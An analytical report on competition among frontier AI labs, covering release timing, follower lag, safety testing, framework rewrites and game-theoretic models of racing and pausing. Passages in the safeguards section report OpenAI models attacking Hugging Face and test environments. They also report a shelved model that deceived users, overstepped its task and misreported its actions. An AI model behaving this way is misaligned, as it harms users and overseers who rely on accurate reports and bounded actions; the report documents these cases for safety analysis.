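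A study of release dates would also need a lot of data. A lab that releases a model every 35 days on average has about an 18% chance of doing so in any given week. If a rival's launch raised that to 27%, which would be a big effect, detecting it reliably would take over 300 weeks that follow a launch and as many that don't. Pooling data from several labs helps, but it requires assuming that they react alike.

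The same paper comes closest to such a test with its finding that Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's. Rivals made 22 of the 30 frontier releases in its data, which cover about two and a half years. If rivals had released at random throughout that period, the typical gap between a rival's release and Anthropic's next one would have been about a month. The shorter gap is mild evidence that Anthropic times its releases around its rivals'. But the finding is based on eight Anthropic releases, and frontier models came out more often towards the end of the period, which shortens the gap expected by chance.

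Labs have a reason to care about timing. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models, a frontier model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of the share it loses in its first year.

*Racing to Release* (2026) studied modified versions of open models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Versions that took longer to appear received less recognition from users, but so did versions that came out among many competitors. A lab with a finished model might therefore hurry to launch before a rival, or wait a couple of weeks for attention to the rival's launch to fade.

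Some commentators suspect that American labs hold back finished models until a competitor gets close. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot's Kimi K3 is consistent with this, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that no public evidence confirms the practice. If labs do this, a rival's launch could change their release dates within days without speeding up any research.

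### How far behind the followers are

The top labs' leads over their rivals have become short. By October 2024, 19 months after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI had largely lost its advantage over the other labs, according to an annual industry review summarized by Fortune (2024). In the spring of 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored between 155 and 159 on Epoch AI's index. Each score's margin of error covered about ten points, which was too wide to rank the models reliably. Meta's score in April matched the scores Anthropic and OpenAI had reached in early February, which would put Meta about two months behind.

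The number of labs with a model above 50 points on Artificial Analysis' index rose from two in early June to six by mid-July. Claude Fable 5 had the top score, but its lead over the second-best model shrank from four points to one.

The top score then rose again. On Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's scores, the best model reached 174 in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, up about 15 points since April. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models, so scores from different months aren't exactly comparable, but those adjustments are usually far smaller than this rise. Lag estimates from the first half of the year may therefore already be out of date.

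For models with published weights, the lag behind the best closed models depends on the test:

| Test | How far open models trail | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI's general index | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Hacking skills, AISI | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Assembling furniture from photos, Epoch AI | about 7 months | September 2026 |
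| Hacking skills, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) is the source of the four-month figure, and the newer Epoch AI figures come from its *Open-weight models* page. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking skills for earlier open models, so open models have narrowed the gap in that area. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

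The general index probably understates how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. All these figures leave out models that closed labs haven't released.

The picture is more dramatic when measured by how long open models take to match a particular closed model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided recent history into eras and timed how soon an open model matched the first closed model of each. It took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1, and 4.8 months in the agent era, which began with Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the time halves with each era. But matching GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus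 4.5 and scored higher on their tests, took six months. With so few eras, the trend depends heavily on which model is chosen to start each one.

A lab that matches a rival's test scores also doesn't necessarily match its product. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might beat Claude Fable 5 on their own combined tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand.

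Still, followers have stayed a few months behind a fast-moving frontier, so they must have been moving quickly too. Copying the leader and seeing that an approach works could explain part of their speed. Better chips and published research could also explain part of it, and these reach followers whether or not the leader releases anything.

### Developers that left the race

Four well-known developers stopped trying to build their own frontier models between March 2024 and early 2025. We would expect some labs to quit if falling behind discourages them.

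| Developer | What happened | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024 | It would sell AI to businesses, and later ruled out competing on ever-larger models |
| Adept | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team in June 2024 | Building its own general models would have taken too much attention away from its product and into fundraising |
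| Character.AI | Its founders returned to Google in August 2024 | Other developers now offered many good models that it could use |
| 01.AI | Alibaba took on much of its model-training team around the start of 2025 | Only large companies could afford to keep training the biggest models |

Adept and 01.AI both cited money. Character.AI's reason was that it could use rivals' models, not that it couldn't beat them. 01.AI also later built products on DeepSeek's models. If a company mainly wants to sell an application, another lab's release can remove its reason to train its own model. However, these are the companies' own explanations, and a company that has just lost its founders will want to present the change as a strategy.

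The timing doesn't suggest that any single launch pushed out the developers that quit. Inflection's founders left 12 days after the company released a model that it said nearly matched GPT-4. If a large lead were the main cause, more developers should have quit in 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of other models, but they left while OpenAI's lead was shrinking.

Costs were also rising fast, and they kept rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In the two-step race, a slightly higher running cost was enough to make a follower quit when it would otherwise have kept trying. Costs probably mattered most in these four cases, but competition was part of the reason they kept rising, because each stronger model raises the standard that the next one has to meet.

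When a weak competitor drops out, the remaining ones may get stronger by hiring its researchers. Most researchers from the companies that dropped out went to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Alibaba, which had more computing power to give them. Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI, helped lead Google's work on Gemini and then joined OpenAI in June 2026, SwiftAlerts reports.

### Developers that entered or came back

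Elon Musk's xAI and China's DeepSeek entered the industry while these four were leaving. Both started in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how much demand there was, and they caught up in very different ways.

xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI, spent heavily. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, suggest that xAI used over seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, then three months old. DeepSeek used roughly a sixteenth of GPT-5's computing for its V3.2 model and came close to o3's score in December 2025, almost eight months after o3's release. A follower could buy its way to within a few months of the frontier or follow much more cheaply at a greater distance.

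Meta fell behind when its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, and it took a year to release Muse Spark. By early September 2026, an updated version had passed every Google model on Artificial Analysis' index. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that a Meta employee said the company still felt behind the leading labs. In the same article, the investment strategist Sonali Basak says a company doesn't need the best model to succeed, and asks whether better AI will help the core businesses that paid for these comebacks.

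Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 but had not released it by September. In the meantime, it released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Outsiders could easily mistake this setback for a sign that Google was discouraged by falling behind and had moved into a niche.

Shao also gives more ordinary reasons. Flash models need less computing power to modify, so several teams could test ideas at once. Customers also wanted cheap models while Google was short of capacity. Google had reportedly discarded candidates for the larger model, too, because they didn't improve enough on Flash.

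In August, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) declared in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of leading again. They had some good evidence. Google had just replaced DeepMind's leaders, and senior researchers were leaving. Google was also selling over a fifth of its upcoming AI chips directly to Anthropic, its strongest rival, which a firm determined to win the race wouldn't normally do.

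But Google had also been moving researchers and computing power into coding since the start of the year, with its co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. It launched Gemini 4 that autumn. On a comparison slide that Willison reproduced, one version scores 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Google hasn't regained the lead, so Kan and colleagues could still be right about that, but Google is clearly competing near the frontier.

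Funding seems to explain which labs stayed in the race better than their distance from the leader does. Google and Meta could cover a bad year from their other businesses, a hedge fund backed DeepSeek, and Musk could raise enormous sums. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI depended on investors who would have had to keep putting in larger amounts. Moonshot and Z.ai are harder to explain this way. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, yet these two smaller developers keep releasing models a few months behind the best. They may be able to continue because matching an existing model costs much less than developing it first.

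## What happened to safety testing, disclosure and safety rules

Frontier labs release models far more often than they did in 2023, and many people suspect that safety work has suffered as a result. OpenAI has cut the time it gives some safety testers, several labs have published safety reports late, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their safety rules with competitors in mind. But labs have also added safeguards that didn't exist in 2023, and in September 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned release because the model did badly in safety tests. Competition probably contributed to several of the cuts, but linking any of them to one rival's release is much harder.

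### Testing time at OpenAI

Most public evidence on testing time is about OpenAI, because its staff and outside testers have talked to reporters more than those of other labs. Rivals may test just as briefly without it being reported.

OpenAI reported six months of safety work and iteration for GPT-4. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the safety team had to fit its main tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week. Members of the team said they felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to keep the launch date, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." They also said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

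OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. An employee who worked on the tests confirmed that they took about a week. The employee thought this was enough to meet the company's requirements but not the best way to test.

The company gave a more reassuring account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, writing that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before the release. Both accounts can be true, because the outside testers worked with unfinished versions at different stages of training, while the hurried week was for the company's formal tests for severe dangers. A week may be enough to run tests that are already prepared, but it leaves almost no time to fix a serious problem and test the model again.

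GPT-4o is also the case with the clearest link to a rival. OpenAI most likely chose the launch date to get ahead of Google's conference, and that date left less time for testing. The pressure came from an event that OpenAI expected, not from a model that Google had already released. Qi's timing model predicts the most hurry in this situation.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. The newspaper's eight sources included people who had tested o3, and some testers had less than a week with that model. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The sources blamed competitive pressure from Meta, Google and xAI. They also complained that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released.

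OpenAI said that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, one of the outside testers, wrote when o3 came out that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time.

With that many sources, the shorter testing periods are fairly well established, but their cause is less clear. OpenAI released o3 later than it had first planned, which doesn't fit a simple rush to beat a rival. It may have finished the final version late and then shortened the testing before launch. Competition could still explain why it didn't wait a few more weeks.

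### The claim of a 40–60% cut

A more precise figure appears in *Racing Dynamics*, a page on an automatically written wiki, which states that safety evaluation periods at major labs shrank by 40–60% after ChatGPT came out. The page attributes this figure to the research organisation RAND but gives no data, method or page number. The RAND analysis it discusses applies the prisoner's dilemma to the race for AGI, and seems unlikely to include a survey of labs' testing schedules.

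The wiki also has a table of testing times before and after ChatGPT. Every reduction in the table is larger than 60%, so it doesn't agree with the RAND figure, although the wiki says it does. The table also gives the wrong percentage for red-team assessments, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It lists a fall from 8–12 weeks to 2–4 weeks as a cut of 75–80%, but the cut is 70% at the midpoints. The table's only stated source is another page of the same wiki.

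The 40–60% figure has no known primary source and shouldn't count as evidence. Labs have never published the testing schedules needed to calculate it.

### Less testing or different testing

A lab can spend less time testing each model without doing less testing overall. By Segreto's count, OpenAI released flagship models about twice as often in 2025 as in 2024, and about three times as often in the first half of 2026 as in 2024. If the same testers had divided their time evenly among the models, each model would have got about half as much testing time as in 2024, and then about a third. But a fall from three months to one week is a cut of over 90%, so more frequent releases can explain only part of it.

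Smaller updates also need less testing. Nobody outside OpenAI had seen anything like GPT-4, so testers had to work out what to look for. When a model is only slightly better than the last one, developers can reuse most of the old tests and safeguards. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI normally requires no extra safety measures for a model fine-tuned or distilled from one it has already judged below the "High" danger threshold, unless it has reason to expect a big jump in ability.

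That is reasonable for any single update, but ten updates that each improve a model by 3% improve it by 34% in total. A lab that compares each version only with the previous one could pass a danger threshold without ever measuring a large improvement.

The biggest change is automation. Under the same framework, published four days after the Financial Times article, every covered model goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". Some also get a "deep dive", which can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or an outside assessment. OpenAI's internal safety group decides when a deep dive is necessary.

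OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and that its tests had to keep up with the faster pace. The release schedule therefore shaped the testing, but OpenAI attributed the schedule to better technology and didn't mention pressure from rivals in that passage.

A lab can rerun automated tests on the final version of a model within hours, which would answer one of the complaints about o3. But these tests are poor at finding dangers that nobody has written a test for. A fixed set of tests could easily miss abilities like those that testers discovered in GPT-4 after two months.

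Anthropic's policy once required tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) says it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Fewer but better tests could be an improvement, though critics could equally say that Anthropic loosened a deadline after missing it.

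Labs probably run many more tests than they did in 2023, because automated tests are cheap and there are more models to test. But slow, open-ended testing by people before a launch has declined. The reports of this at OpenAI are convincing, and this kind of testing would be the most useful for finding an unfamiliar danger.

### Late and missing safety reports

Most leading labs publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, with a new model. Several have released a model before its report.

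| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 87 days later |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 23 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | A short report after about three weeks, a fuller one after about five |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later |

OpenAI said at GPT-4o's launch that the model posed no more than a "medium" risk in any category, but it didn't publish the detailed results until August. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental and that the company would publish a report once the model was generally available. Ordinary users could already try the model, so calling it experimental made little difference to the risk.

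OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need its own report because it wasn't a frontier model. That is consistent with the company's promise, which covers only frontier releases, but OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier.

A late report suggests that a lab cared more about launching the model than about documenting it, but it doesn't show that the lab skipped the tests. No insider or document has linked any of these delays to a rival's release. Competition didn't make the delays unavoidable, since Anthropic faced the same rivals that spring and published a long report on Claude Opus 4 the day it released the model.

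Independent ratings also show uneven effort. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers added new questions and rated some secretive companies, including xAI, for the first time. In its December 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers a D or worse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both scored slightly lower in the previous edition, in July.

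Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. OpenAI now has a rulebook for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in addition to its voluntary one. If developers have published reports more punctually since the law took effect, they may be doing so to avoid fines, even if competition is as intense as before.

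### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Labs rewrite their safety rules in public, so the texts can show whether a rival's behavior matters. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a section on what happens if another developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does not protect it with comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on these conditions:

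- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

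The last condition requires little if the rival has no safeguards, because almost anything is more protective than that. The second condition is the one that could hold OpenAI back, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. It could argue that criminals would use the rival's unprotected model anyway, so loosening its own rules adds little danger. Every other lab could argue the same, and the combined increase in danger could be large even if each lab was right that its own contribution was small.

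According to Fortune (2025), the clause meant OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, when it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The clause does cover Critical models, but the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a dangerous model if its protections were good enough. The clause newly allowed OpenAI to require less protection in response to a rival's release.

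The same document includes another way that rivals' releases can affect OpenAI's safeguards, which press coverage mostly missed. When OpenAI's safety group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that rivals have already released. OpenAI has to announce a change to its requirements, but the framework doesn't require an announcement when a rival's release only makes the existing requirements easier to satisfy.

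OpenAI hasn't publicly announced any use of the clause, though it may have had the opportunity. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High in hacking ability. If the best open models lag by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, they would reach about that level between June and September, and users can often strip the safeguards from an open model. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch over that period.

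Many critics disliked the new framework for other reasons. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the company dropped a category for dangers nobody had thought of yet. Some critics also distrusted OpenAI's motives. A week earlier, 12 former employees had told a court that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

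### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a stronger commitment, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures in place that keep the risks at an acceptable level. If Anthropic couldn't build those measures in time, it would have to stop. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

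The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave competition as a reason. He told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that a board member preferred flexible responses over binding commitments made in advance.

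Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, gives the argument in more detail. It says the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it expected rivals to be careless, and it did not cite a particular release.

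Anthropic gave reasons besides competition, according to MarketNews's summary of the announcement. It had found that danger thresholds were blurrier than it expected, that regulation was slow, and that a single company could hardly meet the requirements Anthropic had planned for the most dangerous models. The last reason is partly about competition, since a company with no rivals could take as long as it needed to meet them.

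The old promise was also less absolute than most reports suggested. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the risk openly and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 let it lower those safeguards without waiting for a rival to behave recklessly.

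The new policy distinguishes between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to make a strong case that even the best-resourced states couldn't steal such a model. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all important development work, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. It commits to following the industry recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

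TIME also reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take precautions without losing the race only if its lead is large enough. A company only a few weeks ahead of its rivals might never think Anthropic's condition applied.

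The change did not immediately weaken existing protections. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and in April it added a line clarifying that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. It isn't publicly known to have paused training under the old promise, so the change has had no visible effect on a particular model. But the public lost a reason to expect a pause if things went badly.

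SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI safety policies, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced some precise thresholds with looser descriptions. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0* wrongly attributes this cut to version 3.0, and people use it as evidence against that rewrite.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. That seems fair, though it is an uncomfortable defence, because if Anthropic would have dropped the promise as soon as it became hard to keep, the promise was never much protection against a race.

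### Where labs added safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its strictest protections yet, including automated filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. This is one of the clearest examples of a lab taking on an extra burden as a precaution.

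Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard. The original standard did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revised one did not cover any sophisticated insiders or any insiders under a state's control. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it meant the company met a slightly easier standard than the one it had published earlier.

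OpenAI's safeguards grew most in the summer of 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face during testing. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also put both models in a simulated test where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a hard task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

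Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needed during development, eWeek reported. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to more secure computers first, while much of its other work waited. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a new alignment test that a model has to pass before OpenAI staff can use it. OpenAI's own accident prompted this sharp rise in safety effort, which came while competition with Anthropic was about as close as it had ever been.

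The best evidence that safety concerns can still stop a release is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

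*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether the model stayed within the limits of its task, and the other whether it accurately described what it had done. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called the predecessor its most aligned model so far, so it was holding the new model to a recent and fairly high standard.

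Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) contrasted the two decisions and noted that Anthropic had given a mid-range model the protections against hacking that it had previously kept for stronger ones. Sonnet 5.5 can't have influenced OpenAI's decision much, since OpenAI must have finished the tests before that day. But OpenAI knew Anthropic was releasing models quickly and still cancelled its release.

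Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company had plenty of other models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers would also have noticed the faults, and few companies want an agent that uses their software without permission and then misreports what it did. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can block a product, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a flagship model over a danger that customers couldn't see.

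### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders have long argued that competition can also improve safety, because rivals will have to match a precaution once a leading lab shows that it is possible and popular. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that other labs can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them, and that good practices attract employees and customers (Amodei, 2026).

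Amodei's most specific evidence is about hiring. He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

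The spread of written safety frameworks is easier to check. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. GovAI counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar frameworks, and notes that laws in California, New York and the EU have built on them. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria.

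However, governments also pushed for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish them. Anthropic's example probably influenced what the governments asked for, but many of the later frameworks might not exist without that request. A document is also much easier to copy than an expensive safeguard.

Labs may have copied each other's exceptions too, since a respected lab can make a loophole look normal just as it can a strict rule. Anthropic was the first to add an exception in case competitors were reckless, in October 2024. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them, and OpenAI added its clause two months later. Each company may have reached the idea alone, because the reasoning is fairly obvious.

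More recently, Anthropic committed in the autumn of 2026 to having outside evaluators work inside the lab with access similar to an employee's, which is more intrusive than writing a policy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot of this practice with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. The timing suggests that OpenAI matched a rival's good practice within weeks, but it may have been responding to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which had recommended similar steps in September.

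The strongest objection, which Amodei admits, is that a lab has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it is ahead, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about what matters to recruits.

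Both men agree that a lab in second place can still influence the others. The case for staying in front depends on how much more influence a leader has than a close follower, and whether that extra influence is worth the extra speed. Amodei gives no estimate of either. OpenAI was copying parts of Anthropic's policy in April 2025, when Anthropic was not clearly ahead, which suggests that a lab can spread a good safety practice without having the best model.

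## Whether a leader that holds back slows its rivals

A lab that can spread good safety practices might also get its rivals to slow down by slowing down itself, either by withholding a finished model from the public or by delaying work on the next one. Withholding a model leaves rivals with less to copy and less information about demand, but the lab's own research continues. The lab would slow its research if it stopped training, but rivals may not know it had stopped.

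The heads of leading labs have said they would like to slow down together. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why firms that all want to stop might keep going.

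### When rivals can see each other stop

In one theoretical model, two firms develop a dangerous technology. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk at any moment of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that stops developing can't restart. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

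A firm continues as long as further development raises its profits at a faster rate than the hazard rate. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the two rates are:

Profit growth = 0.3 + 1 / (1 + exp(*own level* − *rival's level*))

Hazard rate = 0.2 × exp(0.4 × *own level*)

The second term in the profit formula is the gain from taking customers from the rival, which shrinks as a firm gets further ahead. When the firms are level, profit growth is 0.8, and the hazard rate reaches 0.8 at a level of 3.47. If both firms get that far, the following reasoning stops them:

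1. A firm whose rival has just stopped at 3.47 would want to stop too, because the danger now outweighs the extra profit.
2. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop immediately.
3. Stopping first no longer means falling behind, so neither firm has a reason to continue.

A firm that stops earlier also makes its rival stop earlier, though not immediately:

| Level at which the first firm stops | Level at which its rival stops |
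|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 3.47 | 3.47 |

Restraint slows the rival here because a rival that is already well ahead has few customers left to gain. But the firm that stopped early stays behind forever. In this example, that disadvantage is too large for stopping to be worthwhile, so both firms continue to 3.47.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses customers and the danger continues. In another example, the hazard rate is 1, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. These are the values of different outcomes, measured in multiples of current profit:

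| Outcome | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never notices | 0.74 |

Both firms would be more than eight times better off if they stopped together. But if a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to be discovered, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both can end up racing until disaster. When stops are discovered sooner, racing forever is no longer stable, but each firm would still rather stop second, so they race past the safe stopping point for a time roughly proportional to the average delay.

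Fifteen periods is a long limit, since a disaster in this example arrives after one period on average. Even very late cooperation is worth waiting for here because stopping is so valuable. Labs that consider the danger small would need to see each other's decisions much sooner.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle to stopping than delayed news about a rival. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop, whatever they do. With the same numbers and an average delay of two periods, their formulas imply that nobody ever stops if each firm thinks there is less than a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may either stop together or race forever. Above 17%, stopping first can be worth the risk, and at 50% the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4%.

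These percentages are low because the hazard rate is high. If the hazard rate is 0.55 instead of 1, stopping first is worthwhile only when a firm thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to follow.

Faster news about a rival can make cooperation harder, because a firm then loses less by continuing to race until it has proof that the rival has stopped. At a trust level of 8%, two firms can agree to stop together if news takes three periods on average, but not if it takes one. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if news takes about half a period.

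### Slowing down instead of stopping

Labs can slow down without stopping for good, then speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any time. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed, and there is danger only when the most capable technology gets ahead of it. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as safety knowledge.

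Suppose safety knowledge improves at half the maximum speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 when it develops at full speed, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, compared with 0.5 if both pace. When the hazard rate is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger and both firms race.
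- If the rival will race anyway, a firm that slows to half speed gives up growth of 1. It won't do this unless the hazard rate is above 1.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing together, but neither would slow down if it expected the other to race. Either racing or pacing can last.
- Above 1, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer stable.

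The hazard rate here is an average that allows for the danger growing as a race continues. In one example, the rate is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. As a multiple of the scale of current profit, racing is worth 0.345 to the leader, while slowing down is worth 0.340 if its rival never slows down. If the two firms were level, slowing down together would be worth 0.400. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

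Even when pacing works, the follower keeps racing while the leader waits, and both firms pace only once they are level. The follower's work adds no danger in the meantime because the leader's technology sets the hazard rate. But waiting shrinks the leader's lead, which could backfire if labs also choose how careful to be, since a small lead makes the leader cut safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

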